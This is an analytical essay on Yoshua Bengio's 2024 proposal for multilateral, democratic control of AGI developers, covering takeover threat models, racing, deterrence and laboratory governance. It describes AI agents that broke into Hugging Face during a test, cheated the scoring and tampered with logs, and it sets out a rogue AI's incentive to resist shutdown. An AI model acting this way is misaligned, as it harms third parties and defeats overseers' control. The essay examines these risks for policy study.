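# Yoshua Bengio's case for multilateral, democratic checks on the developers of AGI

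## The essay and its premise about superhuman AI

Yoshua Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* is an October 2024 policy essay about who should control AI systems that outperform people. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Bengio and Hinton first warned publicly in May 2023 that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio recalls many debates with LeCun, who holds very different views. The essay begins by citing the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. Bengio's lecture slides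 describe the report as the work of 70 experts, with a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

Bengio wrote the essay for *Intelligent Defense* (2024), a collection published by the Aspen Strategy Group. The group, part of the Aspen Institute, convenes American officials, executives, academics and journalists to discuss foreign policy. The contributors, who included General David Petraeus, the former defence secretary Mark Esper, Senator Chris Coons and the political scientist Joseph Nye, had attended its summer workshop in Colorado that July. The organisers had asked how the United States could use AI to advance its interests, in competition with China, Russia and Iran, while working with allies to limit the worst risks. In their press release for the collection, *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), they stressed the "strategic need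 for U.S. leadership on AI". Bengio's essay fits that brief awkwardly, because he accepts that hostile states with advanced AI would be a danger but argues that racing to develop it first would make other dangers worse.

Three terms recur, of which Bengio defines only the first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly exceeds that ability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Bengio later adds that AGI would "by definition" have at least human-level autonomy once someone gave it a command line on its own servers. This goes beyond his first definition, because a system could match people on tests of knowledge and reasoning and still be poor at running a long project unsupervised. Autonomy matters here because the fear of AI escaping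 human control concerns systems that act.

The essay's premise is that AI able to do AI research could quickly take the world from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Bengio describes four threats: adversaries armed with such AI, the manipulation of democratic politics, a sole holder of ASI overpowering everyone else, and rogue AI, which pursues harmful goals and which no human can stop or correct. He proposes research into AI with safety guarantees, government oversight of developers, laboratories governed jointly by several states, and technology for verifying compliance with a treaty.

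### Two versions of the text

The Aspen version has 33 endnotes. Bengio's website has a version with the same structure and a few changed sentences, three of which are relevant to the argument.

One forecast comes from Metaculus, a site that collects predictions, where "over 20% predict AGI before 2027". The Aspen text supports its short timelines with the opinion of "many leading researchers" and the declared goals of AI companies. A sceptic can attribute both to self-interest, but the Metaculus figure comes from outside the laboratories. The figure is modest, since it leaves an almost four in five chance that AGI would come later.

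Bengio also concedes that research obstacles could delay human-level AI "by many years or even decades", and replies that the precautionary principle requires attention to any outcome that is both plausible and potentially catastrophic. He therefore has to show only that nobody can rule out AGI arriving soon. But the principle does not settle how much to spend or how much power to hand over, so the likelihood and timing of AGI still matter for the more drastic interventions. A government could accept the principle and fund safety research while refusing to place its leading companies under joint international control, on the ground that such control carries dangers of its own.

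The remaining addition is Bengio's argument that multilateral governance and a treaty could reassure authoritarian regimes that have nuclear weapons and fear losing the race to ASI. He describes these regimes as willing to do anything "to lose their power", evidently a slip for "not to lose" it. This may be the most useful sentence in either version for an American security audience, because it gives the United States a selfish reason to share control. A nuclear power that expects permanent defeat might act before it is defeated.

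Smaller edits have a similar effect. The Aspen text calls the potential benefits of ASI "clearly" tremendous, while the website calls this only "plausible". The website also adds "and those who control it" to the Aspen text's passage about preventing any ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

### From automated research to superintelligence

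Bengio's premise starts from the leading companies' open desire to build an AI that can do AI research. If a company trained one as good as the "topmost handful" of its researchers, using tens of thousands of specialised chips, it could then run many copies in parallel, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Bengio estimates that the copies would equal hundreds of thousands of workers, which would expand a research staff of hundreds about a thousandfold. They would develop AIs that are even better at research, and ASI would follow AGI within "a few months to a few years according to some experts".

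The endnote identifying the experts in the Aspen version names only Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. His book-length manuscript of June 2024, *Situational Awareness*, covers the subject in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. In a reply published soon afterwards, Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis. The underlying idea is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

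Aschenbrenner gives the arithmetic that Bengio leaves out. Better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. By 2027 the stock of chips might support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. That is around a million times the effort of a few hundred human researchers. Aschenbrenner estimates that progress would speed up tenfold rather than a millionfold, which is enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

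So even the optimistic version of the argument assumes steeply diminishing returns, and the size of the workforce matters less than it first seems. If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, a tenfold gain from a millionfold increase in effort means λ = 1/6, because (10⁶)^(1/6) = 10. For Bengio's thousandfold increase, the same formula gives a speed-up of (10³)^(1/6), or about 3.2. A decade's progress would then take about three years, which is near the slow end of Bengio's range. This estimate is crude because it takes λ from one author's guess and ignores the feedback from each new generation of AI, which would shorten the time.

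The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that research divides well among parallel workers. Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of people already working in academic machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra effort speeds things up so dramatically.

The other assumption is that computing power, or compute, will not hold the automated researchers back. AI research advances by experiment, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a few hundred people used before might, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "be sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish". Situational Awareness treats this as the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times more effectively because they would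 catch bugs before running anything, choose experiments with better judgement, and learn more from small trials. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, originally needed only a small trial of eight chips for a few days. These predictions are reasonable guesses rather than measurements, though some rest on conversations with colleagues at AI companies.

Aschenbrenner also considers partial automation. If AI does 70% of the job, the people doing the other 30% limit how fast the work goes, and the last tenth may be the hardest part to automate. He allows a couple of extra years for this. Bengio mentions none of these bottlenecks. The "decades" concession on the website is about when human-level AI will arrive. On the step from there to ASI, Bengio says only that there is "no guarantee" the scenario will materialise.

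### The evidence of 2024

Bengio's main sign of technical momentum was o1, a model that OpenAI had released that September and had trained to reason at length before answering. The essay credits it with progress from 35.5% to 97.8% on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. The figures come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), in which GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the 600 puzzles and o1-preview, an early release of o1, solved 97.8%. The best earlier model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, had already solved 62.6%, so the improvement over the previous best was about 35 percentage points, rather than the 62 that the essay implies.

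o1-preview was still a large improvement over earlier models. When the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unfamiliar words, it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model reached 5%. But these puzzles had only three to five blocks. On 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved 23.6%. In 2024, these results supported Bengio's claim that reasoning was improving fast, but gave little support to the further suggestion that long-term planning would soon follow. AI has since moved far beyond o1.

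Bengio cites expert opinion from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. He quotes its finding that 37.8% to 51.4% of those asked, depending on the question's wording, put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. The median answers were 5% or 10%.

The same survey included questions about Bengio's premise, but the essay omits the answers. Assuming that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years later, and a 60% chance thirty years later. The median respondent also thought the argument that a feedback loop in research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years was about as likely to be right as wrong.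 These questions only loosely match Bengio's terms, since the survey's starting point is more demanding than AGI and "vastly better" is more demanding than ASI. Even so, most of the experts whom Bengio cites on extinction considered a transition from AGI to ASI in "a few months to a few years" possible but unlikely.

Their dates deserve less weight. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. That date also depended on how the question was phrased. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put it 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

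### Where the premise stands in late 2026

AI now does a large part of the work of building AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic says its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of the field, OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

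The best estimate of how this affects the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a composite benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

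Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Taken at face value, a doubling is strong evidence that the feedback Bengio described exists. It is well short of Aschenbrenner's tenfold increase, but it comes before full automation, when Bengio and Aschenbrenner expect the large gains.

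It is less clear whether AI can supply the ideas as well as the labour. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent frontier models could invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This result is early and covers only one method, but inventing methods is what Bengio's "topmost handful" of researchers do. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the published research and found systems that, in limited settings, get better at improving themselves, but no demonstration that such gains reliably accelerate.

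Forecast dates for AGI have still moved closer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post infers a median of three years to AGI, but predicts that growth will slow again. In slides from 2025, Bengio had extrapolated an earlier version of the same measure to human-level agency "within 5 years". Both forecasts use the same family of tests, so they are hardly independent. The Metaculus window that Bengio cited closes at the end of December 2026. Aschenbrenner's date for AI that equals the best human researchers was the end of 2027, three months before OpenAI's current target.

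## Why the essay treats sole control and racing as security threats

Bengio distinguishes the four threats because a remedy for one may make another worse. For example, the United States usually responds to hostile states by trying to stay ahead of them technologically. Whether doing so with AGI would make the country safer depends on how the other three threats work.

### Mass destruction and mass persuasion

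AI that can reason about science and write software lowers the skill needed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and for cyberattacks. Bengio again cited o1, the first model that OpenAI rated a "medium" rather than "low" risk for helping with CBRN attacks. OpenAI's own policy barred the release of any model rated above medium. According to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, the 2026 edition of the safety report that Bengio chairs found that advances in AI's scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons, and that attackers increasingly used AI in real cyberattacks.

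Bengio lists this threat under "adversaries", but it applies to anyone who obtains a capable model. An American lead over China would do little to deter a terrorist group, and a stronger American model would be a more attractive target for theft.

Bengio mentions deepfakes as a threat to democracy but worries mainly about personalised persuasion. He cites a study in which, he says, GPT-4 persuaded people much better than humans did once it had access to their Facebook pages. The study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 questionnaire answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, not Facebook pages. Its 820 participants held short text debates with a person or with GPT-4, without knowing which, on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation.

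When GPT-4 had a participant's six answers, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81.7% higher than a human opponent's. If half the participants would have moved towards a human opponent's view, about 64% would have moved towards GPT-4's. The 81.7% estimate is imprecise, with a range of 26% to 161%, and without the six answers GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be chance. Bengio's mistake leads him to understate the danger somewhat, since a campaign can learn six facts about a voter much more easily than it can read the voter's Facebook page.

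Bengio also predicted that people might soon face superhuman persuasion, and in text conversations they now do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers.

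The AI's advantage in persuasion came mostly from volume, rather than from the personal data and special training Bengio had expected. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though by then the human persuaders had no detectable effect.

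These participants had agreed to talk to someone who would argue with them, which most voters never do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

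The experiment covered one policy, and exposure depended on how often people happened to raise it. Still, it is the closest test so far of a company or government quietly steering opinion through a popular assistant, and the effect was tiny. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments have appeared in real politics. Persuasion, as Bengio described it, therefore looks like the weakest of the four threats. A more serious version, which Hackenburg and colleagues point out, is that if all campaigns come to depend on the same few systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions campaigns can use them to argue for.

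### Sole control and the balance of force

Bengio argues that whoever controls the first ASI might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. The controller could be a foreign government, a company or the country's own leader. He mentions a self-coup, in which a leader already lawfully in office seizes unlawful power. The controller might not start with bad intentions, since it could justify these actions by the fear that a rival would do the same.

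Bengio's concern about this threat comes from his view that modern democracy emerged from communication technologies, from postal systems and newspapers to fax machines. These let a majority communicate and coordinate, so no individual could easily defeat it. The first ASI could make it easy for an individual to do so.

This historical account is incomplete. No medieval king or twentieth-century dictator could personally defeat a majority either, so the condition cannot explain why some countries became democracies and others did not. Autocrats have ruled literate, well-connected populations by paying or frightening enough soldiers, police and officials. The two historical works Bengio cites are about the post office in the American Revolution and the computer in the fall of the Soviet Union, so they are more relevant to communication than to force.

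The argument works better if it starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. An ASI that ran weapons, surveillance and administration would remove that need. This version doesn't depend on any claim about where democracy came from, and it applies to the US government as much as to China's. Katzke and Futerman (2024) come close to it in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to ASI, when they write that an ASI would have to place moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

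### Rogue AI

Bengio reasons about machines in the same way. He argues that deals hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and with ASI that is far from certain. An AI could come to oppose humans because someone tells it to, since a few people openly hope that AI will replace humanity. Self-preservation might also arise as a by-product of some different goal, because an agent can do little towards its goal once people have switched it off.

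Bengio calls the reasons for this "mathematical" and cites Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, but does not give the mathematics. For illustration, suppose an agent has a goal that will take 20 years, and each year there is a 5% chance that people switch it off. Its chance of running for all 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Removing the risk would nearly triple its chance of success, almost regardless of what the goal is. For a task that takes one day, the same annual risk comes to about 0.014%, so the agent would gain almost nothing from removing it.

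The claim therefore covers only long-term goals, and only "almost any" of those. The incentive disappears if the goal includes accepting shutdown. It weakens if resistance would probably fail, or if someone else would achieve the goal. For an agent that has the incentive, Bengio describes three steps, the last of which requires far more ability than the first: copying itself across the internet, influencing people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks, and, once robots have made human labour unnecessary, eliminating humanity.

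Developers train agents by rewarding them for success. Bengio also warns that a capable enough agent might seize control of the reward system instead of doing the task, which would give it a reason to stop people from taking that control back.

An incident in July 2026 resembled the start of this route. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI. Around 1,200 agents in separate environments had shared an unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring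 system accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The incident is strong evidence that agents will cooperate in serious wrongdoing for something as ordinary as a test score. It is much weaker evidence of self-preservation, because the agents were pursuing a score rather than trying to keep themselves running. It also fits Bengio's warning that rogue AI could emerge at home through carelessness, since the agents belonged to a leading American company and the victim was another company.

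### Racing against adversaries

Bengio's central claim is that governments must reduce all four threats together, because racing to reach AGI before adversaries "could greatly increase" the other three. Racing leaves less time for safety work, which makes rogue AI more likely. It also ends with one government or company controlling ASI, which could then use it to seize power. Bengio does not explain how racing would worsen persuasion, though presumably the winner's models would also be the most persuasive. He adds that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their own mistakes, so a world with more of them would be more likely to let a rogue AI emerge.

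Bengio treats ASI as a threat whoever owns it, since an American ASI could escape American control or help an American president stay in power unlawfully. Security planners, by contrast, normally count their own side's weapons as protection. But under the rule that governments must reduce the threats together, Bengio cannot simply ask the United States to slow down alone, because that would reduce the danger from an American rogue AI but increase the danger from a Chinese lead. His case against racing therefore depends on treaties and shared laboratories that would slow both sides.

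Aschenbrenner, whom Bengio cites on how quickly ASI could follow AGI, reaches the opposite conclusion. *Situational Awareness* argues that ASI will give "a decisive military advantage", so democracies must have it first. A dictator with ASI and an obedient robotic army and police would no longer have to fear revolt or mutiny. If the United States slowed down, China could overtake it, perhaps using stolen American models, but a comfortable lead would give democracies time to make ASI safe.

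Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is Bengio's argument about sole control, applied to Beijing. The two disagree about whether a country in a race would use its lead to improve safety, and whether American institutions could restrain an American holder of ASI. Aschenbrenner trusts in "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US constitution. That trust is hard to reconcile with his claim that ASI would overwhelm every foreign army, because a domestic opposition is much weaker than a foreign army.

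Bengio answered the argument about China a few months before the Aspen essay. He believes that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies, and fears that AGI could keep autocrats in power or even lead to an autocratic world government. He calls this a "tragic dilemma". He replies that China also fears American AI and is speeding up in response, that borders would not stop a rogue ASI, so the winner's political system would be irrelevant, and that there is enough money to fund both safety and capabilities.

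This gives both governments a reason to want safety research, but not a reason to slow down. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it. It also regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build ASI and accept a 10% risk to humanity. Bengio worries that leaders will give more weight to an adversary's supremacy, which is familiar from centuries of war, than to a loss of control that still seems speculative.

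### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to show that racing is a mistake even for such a government. They assume, as the racers do, that the first state with ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what ASI would mean, and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

One threat from racing is war, because a nuclear power that expects a rival's ASI to neutralise its weapons has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand ASI, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres are hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

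Another danger is loss of control. An ASI can give a state a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for other states to keep up, and that leaves little time to develop ways to control it. The last danger is the concentration of power at home, because the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the race with illustrative payoffs, in which a higher number is better. The first number in each cell is the American payoff. (Their own table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

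| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by refraining if China refrains (10 rather than 2) and by racing if China races (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that China refrains. The United States should then refrain if 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means p is greater than 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

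The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2 here. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back, and if it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government could well choose a value that high if it thought that war was unlikely, its safety methods were good and its constitution was robust. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful, but they take no position on how likely it is.

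The assumption about information is demanding too, because both governments have to recognise that ASI would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals, and each has to believe that the other recognises this. The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker with a single interest. For a leader planning a self-coup, concentrated power is a benefit of racing, even if the country loses by it. A model of rational states leaves out this leader, who is one of the people Bengio most wants to restrain, as well as the companies that currently do most of the racing.

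### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that relies on neither victory nor trust. It predicts that any state close to dominating the world through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotage, starting with covert interference and escalating to bombing if necessary. If all sides expected this, none would try for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, alluding to nuclear deterrence.

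Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks but count them among the dangers of racing. The disagreement is about whether the threat of attack would stop the project or start a war. For deterrence to work, each side must be able to see how far the other has got, and must act before the ASI exists. Both would become harder if automated research compressed years of progress into months.

Sabotage also doesn't address most of the other threats Bengio describes. China might wreck an American data centre to protect itself, but it would have little reason to protect Americans from their own president. And the threat of sabotage wouldn't stop a company from losing control of agents that no foreign government considered dangerous, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

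### Whether the race is a choice

Bengio ends the essay by calling AGI "a race where everyone could lose" and urging readers to use their agency while they still can. A small test of this came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

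Even a leading company can therefore choose to slow down, but doing so has little effect on when the danger arrives. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its decision did not bind its competitors. The estimate comes from a model, and six weeks of security work may be worthwhile even if the rest of the industry does not slow down. But Bengio appeals to collective agency, which one company cannot exercise for the others.

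A year after the Aspen essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) regrouped the threats into three: "destructive chaos from weak actors", concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The newer essay appeared in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of transformative AI in a series inspired by the Federalist Papers. Persuasion and adversaries no longer have their own categories. A terrorist group would now count as a weak actor, and China as a strong one, along with the American government and the AI companies.

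## Government oversight and a network of multilateral laboratories

Safety research is the first of the Aspen essay's four remedies for these threats. Bengio wants researchers to develop guarantees that would still hold for AGI and ASI, before the companies reach AGI. Governments could push companies to do some of this work, for example by clarifying that developers are liable for major harm. But he thinks non-profits with a mission to protect the public may do it better, because they have no commercial reason to compromise. He expects the research to help most against rogue AI, and also against hostile states and the manipulation of democratic politics.

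Bengio would publish only some of the results. Everyone would be safer if methods for evaluating risks and general designs for guardrails were shared. Publishing other results would make every threat worse, because an AI that predicts harm well enough to prevent it must be very capable. He does not say who would decide what to publish, and a single discovery could easily belong in both categories.

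In 2024, only companies were developing frontier AI, and Bengio wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over it. He suspects that regulation, the mildest option, may not be enough, and he considers outright nationalisation unlikely. In a public–private partnership, companies would do frontier work under government oversight and security, and sell safe spin-offs. He says this would help with all four threats, mainly by protecting the most advanced models from theft and misuse.

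Government control only partly addresses the threat of sole control. It would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it would also make it easier for a president planning a self-coup to gain control of an ASI. By Bengio's own rule about remedies, something must therefore restrain the government as well. He proposes multilateral governance to guard against sole control, as well as hostile states and rogue AI. Yet he says the necessary legal and institutional changes could take years. In an emergency, a government could take over its laboratories within weeks and put off the restraints.

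### The 2023 design

The Aspen essay describes the laboratories in one paragraph. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an article for the Journal of Democracy, had set out a fuller design with a narrower purpose. Bengio assumed that regulation would fail somewhere, perhaps in a country with weak rules or because a terrorist group ignored them. He therefore thought humanity needed a "Plan B" of defensive AIs able to defeat a rogue one. By 2024 the network had become his answer to the question of who should develop AGI and ASI.

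The technical work for the two purposes would be similar, since defensive AIs have to be smarter than the AIs they defend against. The newer purpose is politically far more ambitious, because a defence project can exist alongside private developers, but a body meant to build AGI safely achieves little if private companies keep building it unsafely.

In Bengio's 2023 proposal, the network's members would be a coalition of democracies. He argues that democratic governments weigh many interpretations of the facts before acting, as in Bayesian statistics, while a dictator acts confidently on one. Each laboratory would be an independent non-profit with mostly public funding. He rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would push for market share at the expense of safety. For example, an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He rejects direct government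 control because a government might turn the technology against other countries or its domestic opponents. The rules would therefore forbid the laboratories from using AI to achieve military or economic dominance.

An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and some funding. It would also work with a global body, such as the United Nations, that sets standards for all countries, including autocracies. Bengio hopes that this link would stop a few rich countries from accumulating power at the expense of the Global South. The laboratories would share their progress with each other, so that if one member stopped being a democracy or created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable power.

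Neither text says who decides which countries count as democracies, or what happens to a member that stops being one. This is a serious gap, because the network is supposed to survive a member's turn away from democracy. The laboratory, its chips and its model weights would still be on the new regime's territory. Bengio also gives no voting rules, and does not say whether the director, the host government or the umbrella organisation could order a shutdown. He does not define dominance either, though the laboratories would work closely with their members' national-security agencies, and a country with an unbeatable cyberdefence can attack others with less fear of retaliation.

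### The CERN and IAEA analogy

Bengio's examples of arm's-length organisations are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Both are intergovernmental bodies that states created by treaty and still control, although the Aspen essay calls them "non-governmental".

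CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a council of member states in charge and gives each state one vote. The council sets policy, approves the budget, and can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds majority of all members. The IAEA's statute likewise places the agency's director general under the control of a board of member states. The agency also reports to the UN General Assembly and, when appropriate, the Security Council.

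Both documents do bar employees from taking instructions from any government, and commit member states not to influence them. The organisations therefore have some independence from each state individually, but not from their members collectively. This probably suits Bengio's purpose better than a non-governmental body would, because a private charity has little power to resist its host government. But the laboratories could not be fully "independent from any government", as the 2023 article puts it, because a majority of members could change their policy and might one day want to use the AI against everyone else.

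CERN's voting rules would also need changes. If a network of nine states adopted them, five states would make a quorum, and three of those five could settle an ordinary decision by a simple majority. Dismissing the director would take six states. CERN's council has to meet only once a year, which is enough for particle physics, but a laboratory that is losing control of an AI needs someone who can switch it off within minutes. The members could review that decision afterwards.

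The analogy with CERN is weakest on secrecy. CERN is barred from military work and must make its results generally available, whereas the laboratories Bengio proposes would have to keep many of theirs confidential. States also find it easier to share an organisation whose discoveries don't give any of them much power over the others.

The IAEA is a better model for the umbrella organisation. Its statute requires it to distribute the nuclear material it stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration, which is similar to Bengio's reason for wanting several laboratories. But the statute also reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. The same rule for AI would give China a seat, which a coalition of democracies would not. Members can withdraw from both the IAEA and CERN. A state that leaves CERN usually leaves the accelerators behind, but a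 state that left an AI network could keep a copy of the model weights.

### One laboratory or five

If each laboratory had, for illustration, a 2% chance per year of a theft or serious accident, five independent laboratories would have about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of at least one in a given year. Over ten years, the chance would be about 18% for one laboratory and 64% for five.

The network would therefore have more frequent failures but leave any one holder less dominant, and this tradeoff is worthwhile only if the other laboratories can contain most of the failures. If nobody could contain a failure at a single laboratory, the network would have to contain about 80% of its own failures to be equally safe. If there were also a 2% yearly chance that whoever controls the single laboratory uses it to seize power, and the network removed this danger entirely, the required share would fall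 to about 60%. So the case for the network depends on how likely one thinks an abuse of power is compared with an accident, and on how well AI can defend against AI.

The laboratories would not be fully independent, though, because Bengio wants them to share their progress. A hidden flaw in a shared method could make all five fail together, and a thief could steal their shared work by breaking into only the least secure laboratory.

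Bengio argues that a rogue AI from one laboratory would face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. That would help against an AI trying to take over computers that the others were defending, but much less where attack is easier than defence. For example, equally capable AIs could not recall an engineered virus after its release, or get stolen model weights back from everyone who had copied them.

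### Secrecy and the countries outside

Bengio favours secrecy because published defences would help criminals and rogue AIs design attacks around them. Secrecy would also prevent voters from judging what the laboratories were doing in their name. He relies instead on multilateral checks, in which officials from several governments would watch one another. This is better than one government watching itself, but the officials might all share an interest in hiding an accident.

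Outsiders would have even more reason for suspicion. Bengio compares the secrecy to that of military research, except that the enemy would be rogue AI. China would have to trust that rogue AI was the real enemy while a group of mostly American allies secretly built the world's most capable AI. By his own argument about nuclear powers that fear permanent defeat, such a project could provoke the attack or the race he wants to prevent.

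Bengio partly answers this with the ban on seeking dominance, the link to the UN and the promise that safety methods would probably go to all countries. But such a promise reassures countries outside the group only if they can check that it is kept. The Aspen essay mentions laboratories "in different countries" without restricting them to democracies, which leaves room for China to join. If it did, Bengio would have to explain how an autocracy could help run an institution whose design relies on the good judgement of democracies.

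### A third competitor

In November 2025 Bengio and 28 co-authors proposed a more practical version in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). The paper addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China that have substantial AI resources. Bengio and his co-authors estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A bridge power must therefore either depend on foreign AI, which its owner can withdraw, or use less AI and become weaker. The paper proposes that bridge powers avoid this choice by developing frontier models together.

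The projected costs, in billions of US dollars, explain why they would have to pool their money:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
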